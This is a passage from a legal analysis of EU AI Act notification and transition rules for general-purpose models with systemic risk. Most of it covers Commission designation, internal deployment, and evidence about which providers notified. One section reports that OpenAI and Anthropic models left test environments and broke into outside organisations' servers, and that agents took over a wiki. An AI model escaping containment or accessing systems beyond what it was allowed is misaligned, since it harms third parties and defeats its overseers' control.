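No contested case appears to be public as of December 2026. The Commission has been able to accept or reject providers' arguments against classification since 2 August 2025, but its FAQ explains the procedure without mentioning a case, and it does not appear to have published a decision. Some providers may have contested their classification without this becoming public, since the Commission must protect confidential business information.

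### Designation and reassessment

If the Commission designates a model under Article 52(1) because its provider failed to notify, the provider's duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may also face a fine.

Under Article 52(4), the Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Designation does not imply that the provider did anything wrong. The Commission makes an overall assessment using the criteria in Annex XIII. Recital 111 gives examples: the quality or size of the training dataset, the number of business and end users, the types of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. Reach can count heavily, because Annex XIII presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The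 extra duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision.

A provider designated under Article 52(4) can ask for a reassessment after six months. According to the text of Article 52 published by the European Commission, the request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission designated a model on 1 March 2027, the provider could apply from 1 September. If the Commission upheld the designation on 15 November, the provider could apply again from 15 May 2028. The Commission has to take each request into account but can decline to reassess the model. A provider that just thinks the original decision was wrong has no new reason to offer and would have to challenge it in court.

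The right to request reassessment does not extend to models that entered the class by crossing the compute threshold. Under Article 52(2), a provider submits any arguments against classification with its notification, and Article 52(5) offers reassessment only to providers designated under Article 52(4). According to the FAQ, the Commission's decision on those arguments may set conditions for a later reassessment, but a provider that never contested the classification has no such decision to rely on. This looks like a gap in the procedure. The standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that clearly met it at notification could fall far below it two years later, and its provider would still have no clear way to get the classification removed.

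### What a notification sets in motion under the Code

The notification also starts a timetable for companies that have signed the Safety and Security chapter. They first need a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits systemic risks across its models. For each risk, the company normally defines capability tiers and describes the safeguards each would require. It also has to estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier already reached.

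The company later submits a Model Report on the particular model, which contains much more than the notification. In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and provides its evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also includes any available reports from external evaluators and its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

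The table continues the example of the company that approved its plan on 11 January. It assumes the company notifies on the last permitted day and releases the model on 14 June, and it ignores public holidays. The quoted time limits come from the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter.

| Date in 2027 | What is due | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Notification | Two weeks, under Article 52(1) |
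| 22 February | Company confirms its Framework | "no later than four weeks after having notified the Commission" |
| 1 March | AI Office receives the unredacted Framework | "within five business days" of confirmation |
| 14 June | AI Office receives the Model Report | "by the time they place a model on the market" |
| 5 July | Last date for a delayed Model Report | "up to 15 business days" later |
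| 14 December | Updated Model Report, if the model is still among the company's most capable | "at least every six months" |

The company must also confirm its Framework "no later than two weeks before placing the model on the market". This deadline makes no difference here, but it matters when a provider notifies shortly before release. A company that notified on 3 May and planned to release on 24 May would have to confirm its Framework by 10 May, a week after notifying.

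A signatory can use the 15-day delay for the Model Report only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The signatory must also send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape. The six-monthly update also has exceptions, for instance if the model has not changed or the signatory will release a more capable one within a month.

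In the example, the Framework is due a week before training starts. A company with an existing Framework may only need to update it, but a first-time provider has four weeks to write one. Part of that work is organisational, because the Framework has to describe who is responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this part of the Code and identifies four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company can satisfy the Code by giving oversight to a board committee and monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. Few companies could set this up in four weeks, so a first-time provider should start before it notifies.

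Providers that have not signed the Code are not bound by these dates, but they must still meet the duties in Article 55. The European Commission expects them to report how they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with those in the Code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

### Likely filing mistakes

The easiest mistake is to notify late. A legal team may assume that notification can wait until release, because product rules usually apply when a company puts something on the market. Or it may count from the day the training run passes 10^25 FLOP, which in the example would put the deadline at 1 April, more than nine weeks after the correct date. The engineers who reserve the chips will know the relevant figures long before the lawyers do, so the company needs a way to pass them on. Providers would now find it difficult to plead ignorance. Mätzler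 infers from the AI Office's first formal requests in August 2026 that the Office expects providers to have already checked their models against the systemic-risk criteria.

A provider may also mistake a new model for an update. If the company in the example pre-trains a new network in 2028 with more than 10^25 FLOP and sells it as Version 5.1, it must notify again because the earlier notification covered a different pre-training run. This applies even if the architecture and most of the data are the same.

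The European Commission states that providers of open-source models with systemic risk must also notify, so publishing a model's weights (its learned parameters) does not exempt a developer. The Act's open-source exemptions do not cover Article 52, and they do not apply to systemic-risk models anyway. Many models with downloadable weights would not qualify as open-source. The Commission excludes, for example, licences that forbid commercial use or require a separate licence above a certain number of users. Under the Code, publishing the weights ends a signatory's commitment to protect that model against theft, but the signatory should have submitted the notification months earlier.

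## Models already on the market in August 2025

Article 111(3) of the AI Act gives providers whose models were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 two extra years, until 2 August 2027, to "take the necessary steps" to comply. The amended text in *Article 111*, a page of an independent guide to the Act, shows that the Digital Omnibus did not change that deadline. The exemption still matters, even though AI companies replace their products often, because the Commission defines a model so broadly that a product launched in late 2026 can still count as a model from early 2025.

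Article 111(4) contains a similar rule for AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video. Providers of such systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2), which requires machine-readable marking of AI output. That deadline applies to a chatbot, for example, while Article 111(3) applies to the model inside it. A company may therefore have had to start marking its chatbot's output in December 2026 but still have until August 2027 to bring the model into compliance.

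### What the extra two years cover

Article 111(3) refers to "the obligations laid down in this Regulation" and makes no exceptions, so it covers notification as well as the safety duties. The Guidelines set no earlier date for notifying the AI Office of existing models. A provider that in May 2025 began selling a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP can therefore wait until summer 2027 to report it.

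The deadline for notification is less certain. In its general FAQ, the European Commission tells these providers to comply *by* 2 August 2027, so the notification should have arrived by then. In its Service Desk FAQ, it writes that the Act will apply to existing models *from* that date, so the two-week notification period might only begin on 2 August and end on 16 August. The first version follows the wording of the Act, and a provider would be wise to rely on it.

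Waiting also makes it easier to contest the classification. The Commission would compare a model from spring 2025 with the most advanced models of 2027. The older model will probably be far behind unless the provider has kept improving it, and the provider can submit benchmark results to show this. If the provider files early enough to get a favourable answer before August 2027, the extra duties may never apply to that model.

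The Commission could try to bring an old model into the systemic-risk class sooner by designating it, but this would have little effect before August 2027, because the resulting duties are presumably subject to the same transitional period.

### Models not yet released on 2 August 2025

The transition depends on when a model reached the EU market. A model that finished training in July 2025 but was first released in September gets no extra time. Neither does a model that was on sale only in the United States that summer, unless another company had already released a product containing it in the EU, because the Commission generally treats that as placing the model itself on the EU market.

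For unreleased models, the usual two-week notification period would often have started, and sometimes ended, before the duty to notify existed. In its Guidelines, the European Commission therefore counted from 2 August 2025 and expected a notification by 16 August from every provider that had trained, was training or was planning to train a systemic-risk model for later release. "Planning to train" makes more sense when read together with the rule on first estimates, so that a plan counted once the provider could calculate that the model would cross the threshold. Read alone, the phrase has no time limit and could in theory include a vague ambition for 2028.

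The Commission was more flexible about the other duties, though this did not extend the time for notification. It asked providers that expected difficulties to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply. It promised particular consideration for companies that had never put a systemic-risk model on the market, partly so that they could release their first one on time. It also planned to take into account that external model evaluation was still a young field with inconsistent methods.

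### Gaps in old records

Some duties are hard to meet for an existing model because its developer cannot change how it collected the training data and may not have kept a record of what it collected. Under the Guidelines, providers of existing models do not have to retrain a model or make it "unlearn" material if this is impossible for past actions, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify each case in their copyright policy and in the public summary of training content.

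Read strictly, this excuses providers only from retraining and unlearning. But the requirement to disclose missing information would make little sense if providers had to supply it anyway. According to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*, developers of existing models can state in the summary that information is unavailable or would be disproportionate to provide. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) says more cautiously that there "appears to be some leeway".

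A company that trained a model on web pages in 2023 and kept no list of the sites can explain this in its training-data summary. The missing list does not excuse it from the safety duties, because it still has the model and can test, for example, whether it can assist with a cyberattack. Missing records do not excuse the company from notifying either, since it could estimate its compute from the bills for the chips it rented.

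### When a new release is still the old model

The Guidelines apply the transition to existing models "throughout their entire lifecycle". As with notification, a model's lifecycle includes everything its provider does after the large pre-training run begins. An existing model therefore keeps that status however much fine-tuning and reinforcement learning follows, and whatever the provider calls the result. The European Commission acknowledges in its Service Desk FAQ that the transitional period may still apply to a "release" happening now.

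The rule can cover very large changes. For example, a provider could launch a model in June 2025 after training it with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then use another 4 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning in 2026 and sell the much stronger result under a new name. The total would be 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly five times the threshold, and the provider would have done most of the training after the duty to notify began. Under the wording of the Guidelines, it would still have until August 2027 to notify.

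The Commission had considered a stricter test. In the *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a working document from April, the AI Office proposed that a provider's changes to its own model could create a "distinct model". For systemic-risk models, this would happen if the changes significantly altered the risk. The Office would presume a significant alteration if the changes used more than a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 16,384 H100 chips at 40% utilisation performs that many operations in about six days. Under the draft, the provider in the example would have lost the transition period early in its reinforcement learning.

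The final Guidelines kept a one-third test only for companies that modify another company's model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares the two versions and notes that, under the draft, a company's changes to its own model could also create a new model. The Commission says the final rule is meant to provide legal certainty. The draft test would have required providers to decide which of their many updates counted as one modification, which would have been hard for a company that trains its models continuously.

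The Act gives some support to each version. Its rules apply to high-risk AI systems already on the market only if those systems later undergo significant changes. The lawmakers included no such condition for models, which suggests that they wanted one fixed date regardless of later changes. But recital 97 states that developers can modify or fine-tune models "into new models", and it does not limit this to companies other than the original developer. A court could use that recital to reject the Commission's broad definition. Clifford Chance therefore says the Guidelines support a provider's argument for keeping the transition but do not settle the matter, and it advises companies to weigh all the available documents.

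Companies that modify another company's model apparently have less time to comply. Meta could spend 2 × 10^25 FLOP on further training of Llama 3.1 405B and still have until August 2027. An unrelated company that did the same would pass the one-third mark and would apparently have to notify within two weeks, because its modified version reached the market after the cut-off. Clifford Chance also reads the rule this way but expects difficulties in practice. The two versions could have the same capabilities and risks, so it is hard to justify treating them so differently. The best explanation is administrative, since the AI Office already knows whom to ask about Meta's model but may never have heard of the other company.

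A provider clearly loses the transition period when it carries out a new large pre-training run, but developers rarely announce which run a product comes from.

### Six releases around the cut-off date

The table applies the Commission's rule to six well-known releases from 2025, using the launch dates the companies announced. The last two columns contain inferences, because neither the Commission nor the AI Office appears to have classified any of these releases publicly.

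| Release | Launch in 2025 | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March as a preview, 17 June in full | Existing model | On sale before 2 August |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 22 May | Existing model | On sale before 2 August |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | Existing model | On sale before 2 August |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 5 August | Probably the same existing model as Opus 4 | Anthropic presented it as an upgrade |
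| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 5 August | Probably new, but below the threshold | No known earlier version, modest training compute |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August | Uncertain | OpenAI has not identified the pre-training run |

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a digital policy organisation, gives the same date for GPT-5 and lists it among models released in the EU after the rules took effect. The results for the other models are based on the assumption that each reached EU customers on its launch day. This assumption matters most for Grok 4, which launched less than four weeks before the cut-off. If xAI had first offered it in the EU in August, it would be a new model, unless it came from the same pre-training run as an earlier Grok already on sale there.

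A model's launch date alone can mislead about whether the transition covers it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 three days after the rules began to apply, but described it as an upgrade to Opus 4 and published an addendum to the earlier model's safety report. This suggests that Opus 4.1 is the same model with further training, although Anthropic has not confirmed this. If so, the transition covers Opus 4.1 as well as Opus 4.

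OpenAI released gpt-oss as two sets of downloadable weights. It reported that the larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, which at 40% utilisation is about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if every chip had run at the full speed the Commission uses in its examples, the total would be 7.5 × 10^24. Generating non-public synthetic data could have added to the compute, but on these figures the model was below the threshold and OpenAI had no duty to notify the Commission. The ordinary duties for general-purpose models applied from the day of release, except those from which open-source models are exempt.

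GPT-5 is the hardest case. If OpenAI built it on a new large pre-training run, the company should have notified the Commission by 16 August 2025, and the other duties applied at launch. If OpenAI built it on the pre-training run used for an earlier product, the company has until August 2027 to comply, however much it improved the model. OpenAI's published description of the training data, which Open Future reproduces in full, lists public, licensed and user-provided material but does not mention the run. GPT-5 is also a family of models, which may come from different runs.

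Google has been clearer about Gemini 3 Pro, which it launched in November 2025. It wrote in the model card that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. By Google's account, then, Gemini 3 Pro is a new model and does not get the transition period for models already on the market in August 2025.

### How the AI Office has handled the transition

The Commission has explained the rule in general terms and promised that the AI Office will help providers of existing models prepare for August 2027. It does not appear to have published a list of existing models or a decision on any disputed release.

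Without either, outsiders struggle to hold companies to their other duties. In December 2025, Open Future criticised OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral for releasing GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series without adequate summaries of their training data. It argued that the companies might be waiting for each other or for enforcement to begin. It assumed that all these products were new models because the companies had released them after 2 August. That assumption is sound for Gemini 3 Pro, but under the Commission's rule OpenAI could reply that GPT-5 belongs to an older model and that its summary is not due until 2027. OpenAI does not appear to have made this argument in public, but it could have made it to the AI Office without outsiders knowing.

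### Whether two years was too long

The case for a long transition is strongest for documentation. According to Clifford Chance, the Commission published its template for the training-data summary on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. A company that had trained its model in 2024 could not have kept its records in that format. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* calls the transition "sensible" because compliance takes so much time and effort to plan and carry out. A single date also means that providers and the AI Office don't have to argue about every model then on sale.

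Every general-purpose model on sale in the EU on the morning of 2 August 2025 counted as an existing model, so the new safety duties did not yet cover any of the models people were using. Some of those models will be obsolete before the duties apply to them. The broad definition of a model widens this gap, because a developer can use reinforcement learning to make a model much more capable without ending its transition period. The definition also gives companies a reason to keep building on an old training run, but probably a weak one, since a developer that needs a better base model to compete is unlikely to go without one just to postpone compliance.

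Lawmakers could have reduced this drawback by setting different dates for different duties. Notifications are short, so providers could have sent them for existing models in August 2025 and still had two years for their training-data summaries. The AI Office would then have known from the start which systemic-risk models were in use. The duty to evaluate models could also have started earlier, since a provider can test an old model as easily as a new one.

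By December 2026, the exemption has probably lost most of its effect for the leading developers, because they have replaced their mid-2025 flagships. OpenAI, Google and Mistral all released new flagship lines within about four months of the cut-off. The duties have applied in full to replacements that came from a new pre-training run, as Gemini 3 Pro did. Companies seldom disclose whether a model came from a new run, so the number of such replacements is unknown, and some current products may still be based on runs from before August 2025.

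Older models with downloadable weights will remain exempt the longest. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. Meta will have to bring the model into compliance by August 2027 unless it successfully contests the classification first.

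## Models withheld from release or used only inside the company

In the Commission's view, a company that trains a model using more than 10^25 FLOP and plans to sell it in the EU must notify the Commission well before release. This duty probably does not apply if the company has no such plan and uses the model only for research. It is less clear whether a company must notify the Commission of a model that it supplies to a few chosen customers, or keeps for its own staff and uses to build its products. No court appears to have ruled on these cases, and the Commission does not appear to have published a decision on them. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out the arguments on both sides and treats the matter as open.

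### Where the texts conflict

Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market. For AI systems, but not for models, the article also covers "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU.

Three exclusions narrow the scope further. The definition in Article 3(63) leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.

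The duty to notify does not fit easily with the exclusions for work before release, because the two-week period can start before training, when every model is still in development. According to a legal briefing on Lexis+, the Commission's questions and answers list notification among the duties that arise at this stage. But if the definition is read literally, there is no general-purpose AI model to report before release and no provider to report it. Early notification makes sense only if the duty also binds developers that intend to release a model. The European Commission took this approach in its Guidelines, which asked for notifications in August 2025 of models that companies were training for later release.

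Both sides can quote recital 97, which ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* reproduces. It contains four relevant statements, in this order:

- If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and sells that system or puts it into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
- The duties do not apply to a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.
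- Systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".
- The definition should not cover models that developers use before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping.

In its Guidelines, the European Commission turned the exemption for internal processes into a rule about which internal uses put a model on the market. It considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. The Commission does not explain what makes work "essential".

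### The case for leaving unreleased models out

The best argument for exemption is that the articles contain two triggers for systems and only one for models, and a court would normally assume that lawmakers intended the difference. The word "always" in recital 97 cannot supply the missing trigger, because a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. Also, "always" refers to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and the next sentence of the recital excludes research models from the definition.

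In *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese legal commentary, Zhang Ying combines the definitions of a model, a provider and placing on the market, and similarly concludes that an internal research model its developer never meant to release falls outside them. She considers this a flaw in a law written for finished products. She adds that the Commission could still designate such a model, though it would remain arguable whether the duties extended to tests before release. Even designation looks doubtful, because Article 51 lets the Commission classify only general-purpose AI models, so it could not designate a model that the definition excludes.

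The Act's concept of systemic risk also supports exemption, because this risk spreads through the products that others build on a model, and a model with no customers has no such products. Finally, lawmakers who want to regulate internal use can do so explicitly. Pistillo notes that California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally. But California passed that law after the EU adopted the AI Act, so it is weak evidence of what the EU intended.

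### The case for bringing them in

An intention to sell the model is the simplest ground for requiring notification. If that intention did not count, a developer could call every model a research project until launch, and the Commission would lose the early warning that Article 52 is meant to provide. Intention can be hard to prove, however. A signed customer contract or a release date in a board paper would show this intention, but a general hope of using the research in a future product probably would not. If a company trained a model as an experiment in January and decided in June to sell it in the EU, the two-week notification period would presumably start in June.

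Internal use is more contested. Pistillo argues that staff rarely work with a bare model. They use it through software that gives it tools, permissions and access to data, which makes it part of an AI system. A company that supplies such a system for its own use in the EU puts it into service, and under recital 97 the model inside then counts as placed on the market. He also warns that the Act could otherwise produce an odd result, covering a company's internal systems built on narrow models while exempting those built on its most capable ones.

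This argument is weaker when a developer uses its model only outside the EU. Article 3(11) refers to own use "in the Union", so a developer whose staff all work in California could reply that it has put nothing into service in the EU. Pistillo answers that the Act may still apply if the developer has staff in the EU who use the system, or if someone uses its output there. But those provisions concern systems, and a duty to notify a model would need a further argument.

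The exemption for scientific research may cover fewer models than it appears to. Pistillo compares it with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats scientific research more leniently than product research. REACH distinguishes the two by purpose and by scale, limiting scientific work to one tonne of a substance per year under controlled conditions. By analogy, a small model trained to behave deceptively so that researchers can study it would be exempt, but a model used to improve the training of the next product would not. Few models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would count as laboratory scale. But Pistillo concedes that scale is a doubtful criterion, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and still used for science, and that EU data protection law counts applied and privately funded research as scientific.

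An unreleased model can also fall under the Act through its link to a released one. Under the Guidelines' broad definition of a model, an unreleased version from the same large pre-training run would have the same status as the product already on sale. Huxiu observes that developers usually upgrade existing models rather than build frontier models from scratch, so this situation is probably common. The provider would have to meet the safety duties for the unreleased version but would not have to notify again. If the product was on sale before 2 August 2025, the transitional period would cover the unreleased version too.

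### Claude Mythos and its selected users

Anthropic's Claude Mythos is exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. In spring 2026 the company withheld it from general release and gave access to selected technology and cybersecurity companies through a programme called Project Glasswing. Early users included Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, according to the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026).

The Commission first wanted information about Mythos, and later access to it. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that it was seeking information about the model's systemic risks under the rules for general-purpose AI, according to Tech Jack Solutions, which cites Courthouse News. This implies that the Commission thought those rules relevant to a model not yet on general sale. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, was more careful before a committee of the European Parliament on 6 May. LaCasse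 reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that she told members Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction from 2 August in order to operate in the EU. She hoped Anthropic would honour the Code of Practice if it released Mythos to the public. Neither point settles whether the Act already covered the model.

By mid-May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic. Regnier would not say whether it had asked for access to Claude Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. At the end of May, Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) cited anonymous sources who expected Commission officials to request access in San Francisco. Anthropic then offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model, but the US government restricted its export.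 On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The US government had lifted the restrictions by mid-July.

These talks do not show whether Anthropic notified the Commission of Mythos. A notification contains a compute estimate, whereas the Commission wanted to examine the model itself, and it had no power to compel access before August. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission appears to have confirmed a notification. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported in May that the Commission had not yet used its power to deem a model a systemic risk. That does not show whether Anthropic notified Mythos either, because the Commission does not need to designate a model that its provider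 has notified.

A model released to only a few customers can still count as placed on the market. The Act sets no minimum number of customers, and the Guidelines count a model that a provider copies onto a single customer's own servers. Whether the model is on the EU market depends on where the customers are. If one of Anthropic's partners used Mythos in an office in Munich, Anthropic had arguably placed it on the EU market, even if it charged nothing. If the partners used it only in the United States, the Commission would have to show that one of them had built Mythos into a product for the EU, and using Mythos to repair a product does not build it into that product. Even if a partner had built it in, Anthropic could avoid becoming the provider by clearly excluding distribution and use in the EU.

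For notification, however, Anthropic's release plans matter more than where its partners are located. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) describes Glasswing as a way for organisations to test Mythos before Anthropic released it more widely. If the planned wider release included the EU and the model came from a new training run above the threshold, the notification was probably due before any partner received access. This inference is based on press reports and is not a finding about Anthropic's compliance.

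### The models that left their test environments

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, had left a closed test environment and broken into servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 30 July Anthropic reported that three Claude models had reached the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) summarises both disclosures.

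OpenAI's technical report found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". Andrš (2026) quotes this finding in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and argues that companies cannot assume the Act exempts models they keep in-house. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, cautions that Europe's rules may not cover the internal-only model.

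The Commission has been firm about its powers but less clear about which models they cover. It sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, said the subjects included security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. On 11 September, Regnier called the Act "fully enforced" and mentioned the power to restrict, withdraw or recall models. Withdrawal and recall make sense only for a model that is already available, but the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

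OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but an incident report is separate from a model notification, which a provider must submit even if no incident occurs. No public source appears to confirm a notification for any of the models in these tests.

Incident reports are also weak evidence that a provider has notified the AI Office of a model. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious-incident report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over. Only providers of systemic-risk models have a duty to file such reports, so this one suggests that OpenAI accepts it has at least one such model, but does not show which one. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Commission did not name the article under which OpenAI filed the report. He doubts that the event met the legal threshold and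 notes that the Code of Practice encourages reporting by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

If OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU at the time of the test, the exclusion for testing before release could not apply to it, and any duty to notify the AI Office of it would have arisen long before the incident. OpenAI's research model would share GPT-5.6 Sol's status if both came from the same pre-training run. If OpenAI trained the research model separately and used it only for experiments, the company has a good argument that it had nothing to notify. An escape does not count as the "testing in real world conditions" that Article 2(8) excludes from its exemption, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose.

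*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. This case is probably easier because a released model was involved. If a separately trained research model had acted alone, the AI Office would first have had to show that the Act applied to that model.

### What an official ruling would have to decide

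The Commission could clarify its position by revising the Guidelines, but only the Court of Justice could give a binding answer, for instance if a company challenged a fine for failing to notify the Commission of an internal model.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does work on the company's own products end the research exclusion? | A model that writes code for a chatbot may need a notification even if nobody outside the company uses it | The company must notify only if it releases the model or plans to |
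| Does internal use outside the EU count if the resulting product is on sale there? | The rule reaches developers whose staff are all in California | The rule depends on where the staff or systems are |
| Is an unreleased version the same model as a product from the same pre-training run? | The earlier notification covers it, and so do the safety duties | The company must assess each version separately |

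The Commission has the better argument on the first question when a company regularly uses a model for work that a product depends on, because the company is then no longer using the model solely for research. The Commission's position on the second question is harder to defend, since the Act's rules on placing a model on the market all refer to supply in the EU.

Until there is a ruling, a developer that is unsure whether the Act applies to its model can notify with little effort, because the filing is short. But notifying may look like an admission that the Act applies, and the procedure for contesting a classification does not cover the argument that it doesn't. A company that takes this view would have to state it in a covering letter, or not notify and risk a fine.

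## Which providers are known to have notified

As of December 2026, no official statement or company disclosure appears to identify a provider that has notified the Commission of a particular model. The Commission has confirmed only in general terms that developers of the most advanced models are sending it information. The evidence about individual companies consists of press reports about their contacts with the AI Office and inferences from training compute. It suggests that several companies probably had to notify, but it doesn't show that they did.

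### What the Commission has confirmed

The closest thing to official confirmation is an answer on the AI Act Service Desk, which the European Commission wrote before its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The Commission says that a provider must notify it on learning that a model in development will be among the most advanced. It adds that providers have to identify systemic risks and reduce them, and that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice to do so. According to the Commission, the AI Office has "therefore received information" since 2025 and held dialogues with providers to improve how they manage those risks.

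The information could include notifications, since the answer gives notification as its first example of what providers must do. But "therefore" directly follows the sentence about managing risk and the Code, so the information may instead mean the Safety and Security Frameworks and Model Reports that signatories send the AI Office. In that case, the statement would be true even if some signatories had never submitted a notification. At least one notification had probably still arrived, since the duty had applied for most of a year, the filing is short, and the answer would be badly misleading otherwise.

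The phrase "most of the relevant providers" also implies that the Commission has a particular group of companies in mind and that some of them have not signed. The Commission doesn't explain how it chose the group. It may have used notifications, its own monitoring of the market, or both.

Other evidence suggests that the information was incomplete. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, March 2026) quotes an official as saying that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, even through the mandatory summary of training data. Some smaller providers had been more forthcoming. The official was discussing the rules for general-purpose models as a whole, so the remark doesn't show that any large provider failed to notify, but it is a reason not to assume that large companies had done everything the Act required by then.

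Much of the official silence is due to confidentiality. The Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, confirms that the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act protect what signatories send to the AI Office. A company may announce its own notification but has little reason to. The filing is often due before training starts, so a company that announced it promptly would be telling competitors that a large new model was coming.

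### How many models and developers are above the threshold

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers that it estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP. Its list runs to mid-2025. OpenAI developed eight of the models, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, Mistral, xAI, Inflection and the Chinese company Zhipu AI developed two each, and Nvidia, Aramco, ByteDance and Huawei one each. Epoch believes another 22 models are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule them out.

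Epoch grades nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative, and gives no figure for eight of the speculative ones. If a developer has disclosed too little for a direct calculation, Epoch often estimates compute from the model's scores on standard tests.

Epoch checked how well test scores predict compute by applying the method to models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put the model above the threshold. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gave 2.6 × 10^25 instead of 3.8 × 10^25, both of which are above the threshold.

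Errors of this size matter most for models near the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Epoch estimates Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25, partly from test scores. If that figure is 2.2 times too high, the true one is about 7.3 × 10^24 and the model is below the threshold. Epoch's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 is more speculative, but that model is more clearly above the threshold. Epoch thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, and the bottom of that range is five times the threshold.

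The list cannot show how many notifications the Commission should have received. Almost all of the models came out before 2 August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to notify the Commission of any that were on the EU market by then. Some may never have been on sale in the EU. One notification can also cover several releases from the same pre-training run. For example, Epoch lists OpenAI's o1 separately from GPT-4o, but thinks OpenAI probably built o1 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o, the two would need only one notification.

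More models have certainly crossed the threshold since mid-2025, but Epoch AI's list doesn't include them. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times the threshold. Epoch AI separately projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, so even more models should fall under that presumption. But the projection extrapolates past trends, and it would be too high if developers came to rely more on better algorithms than on larger runs.

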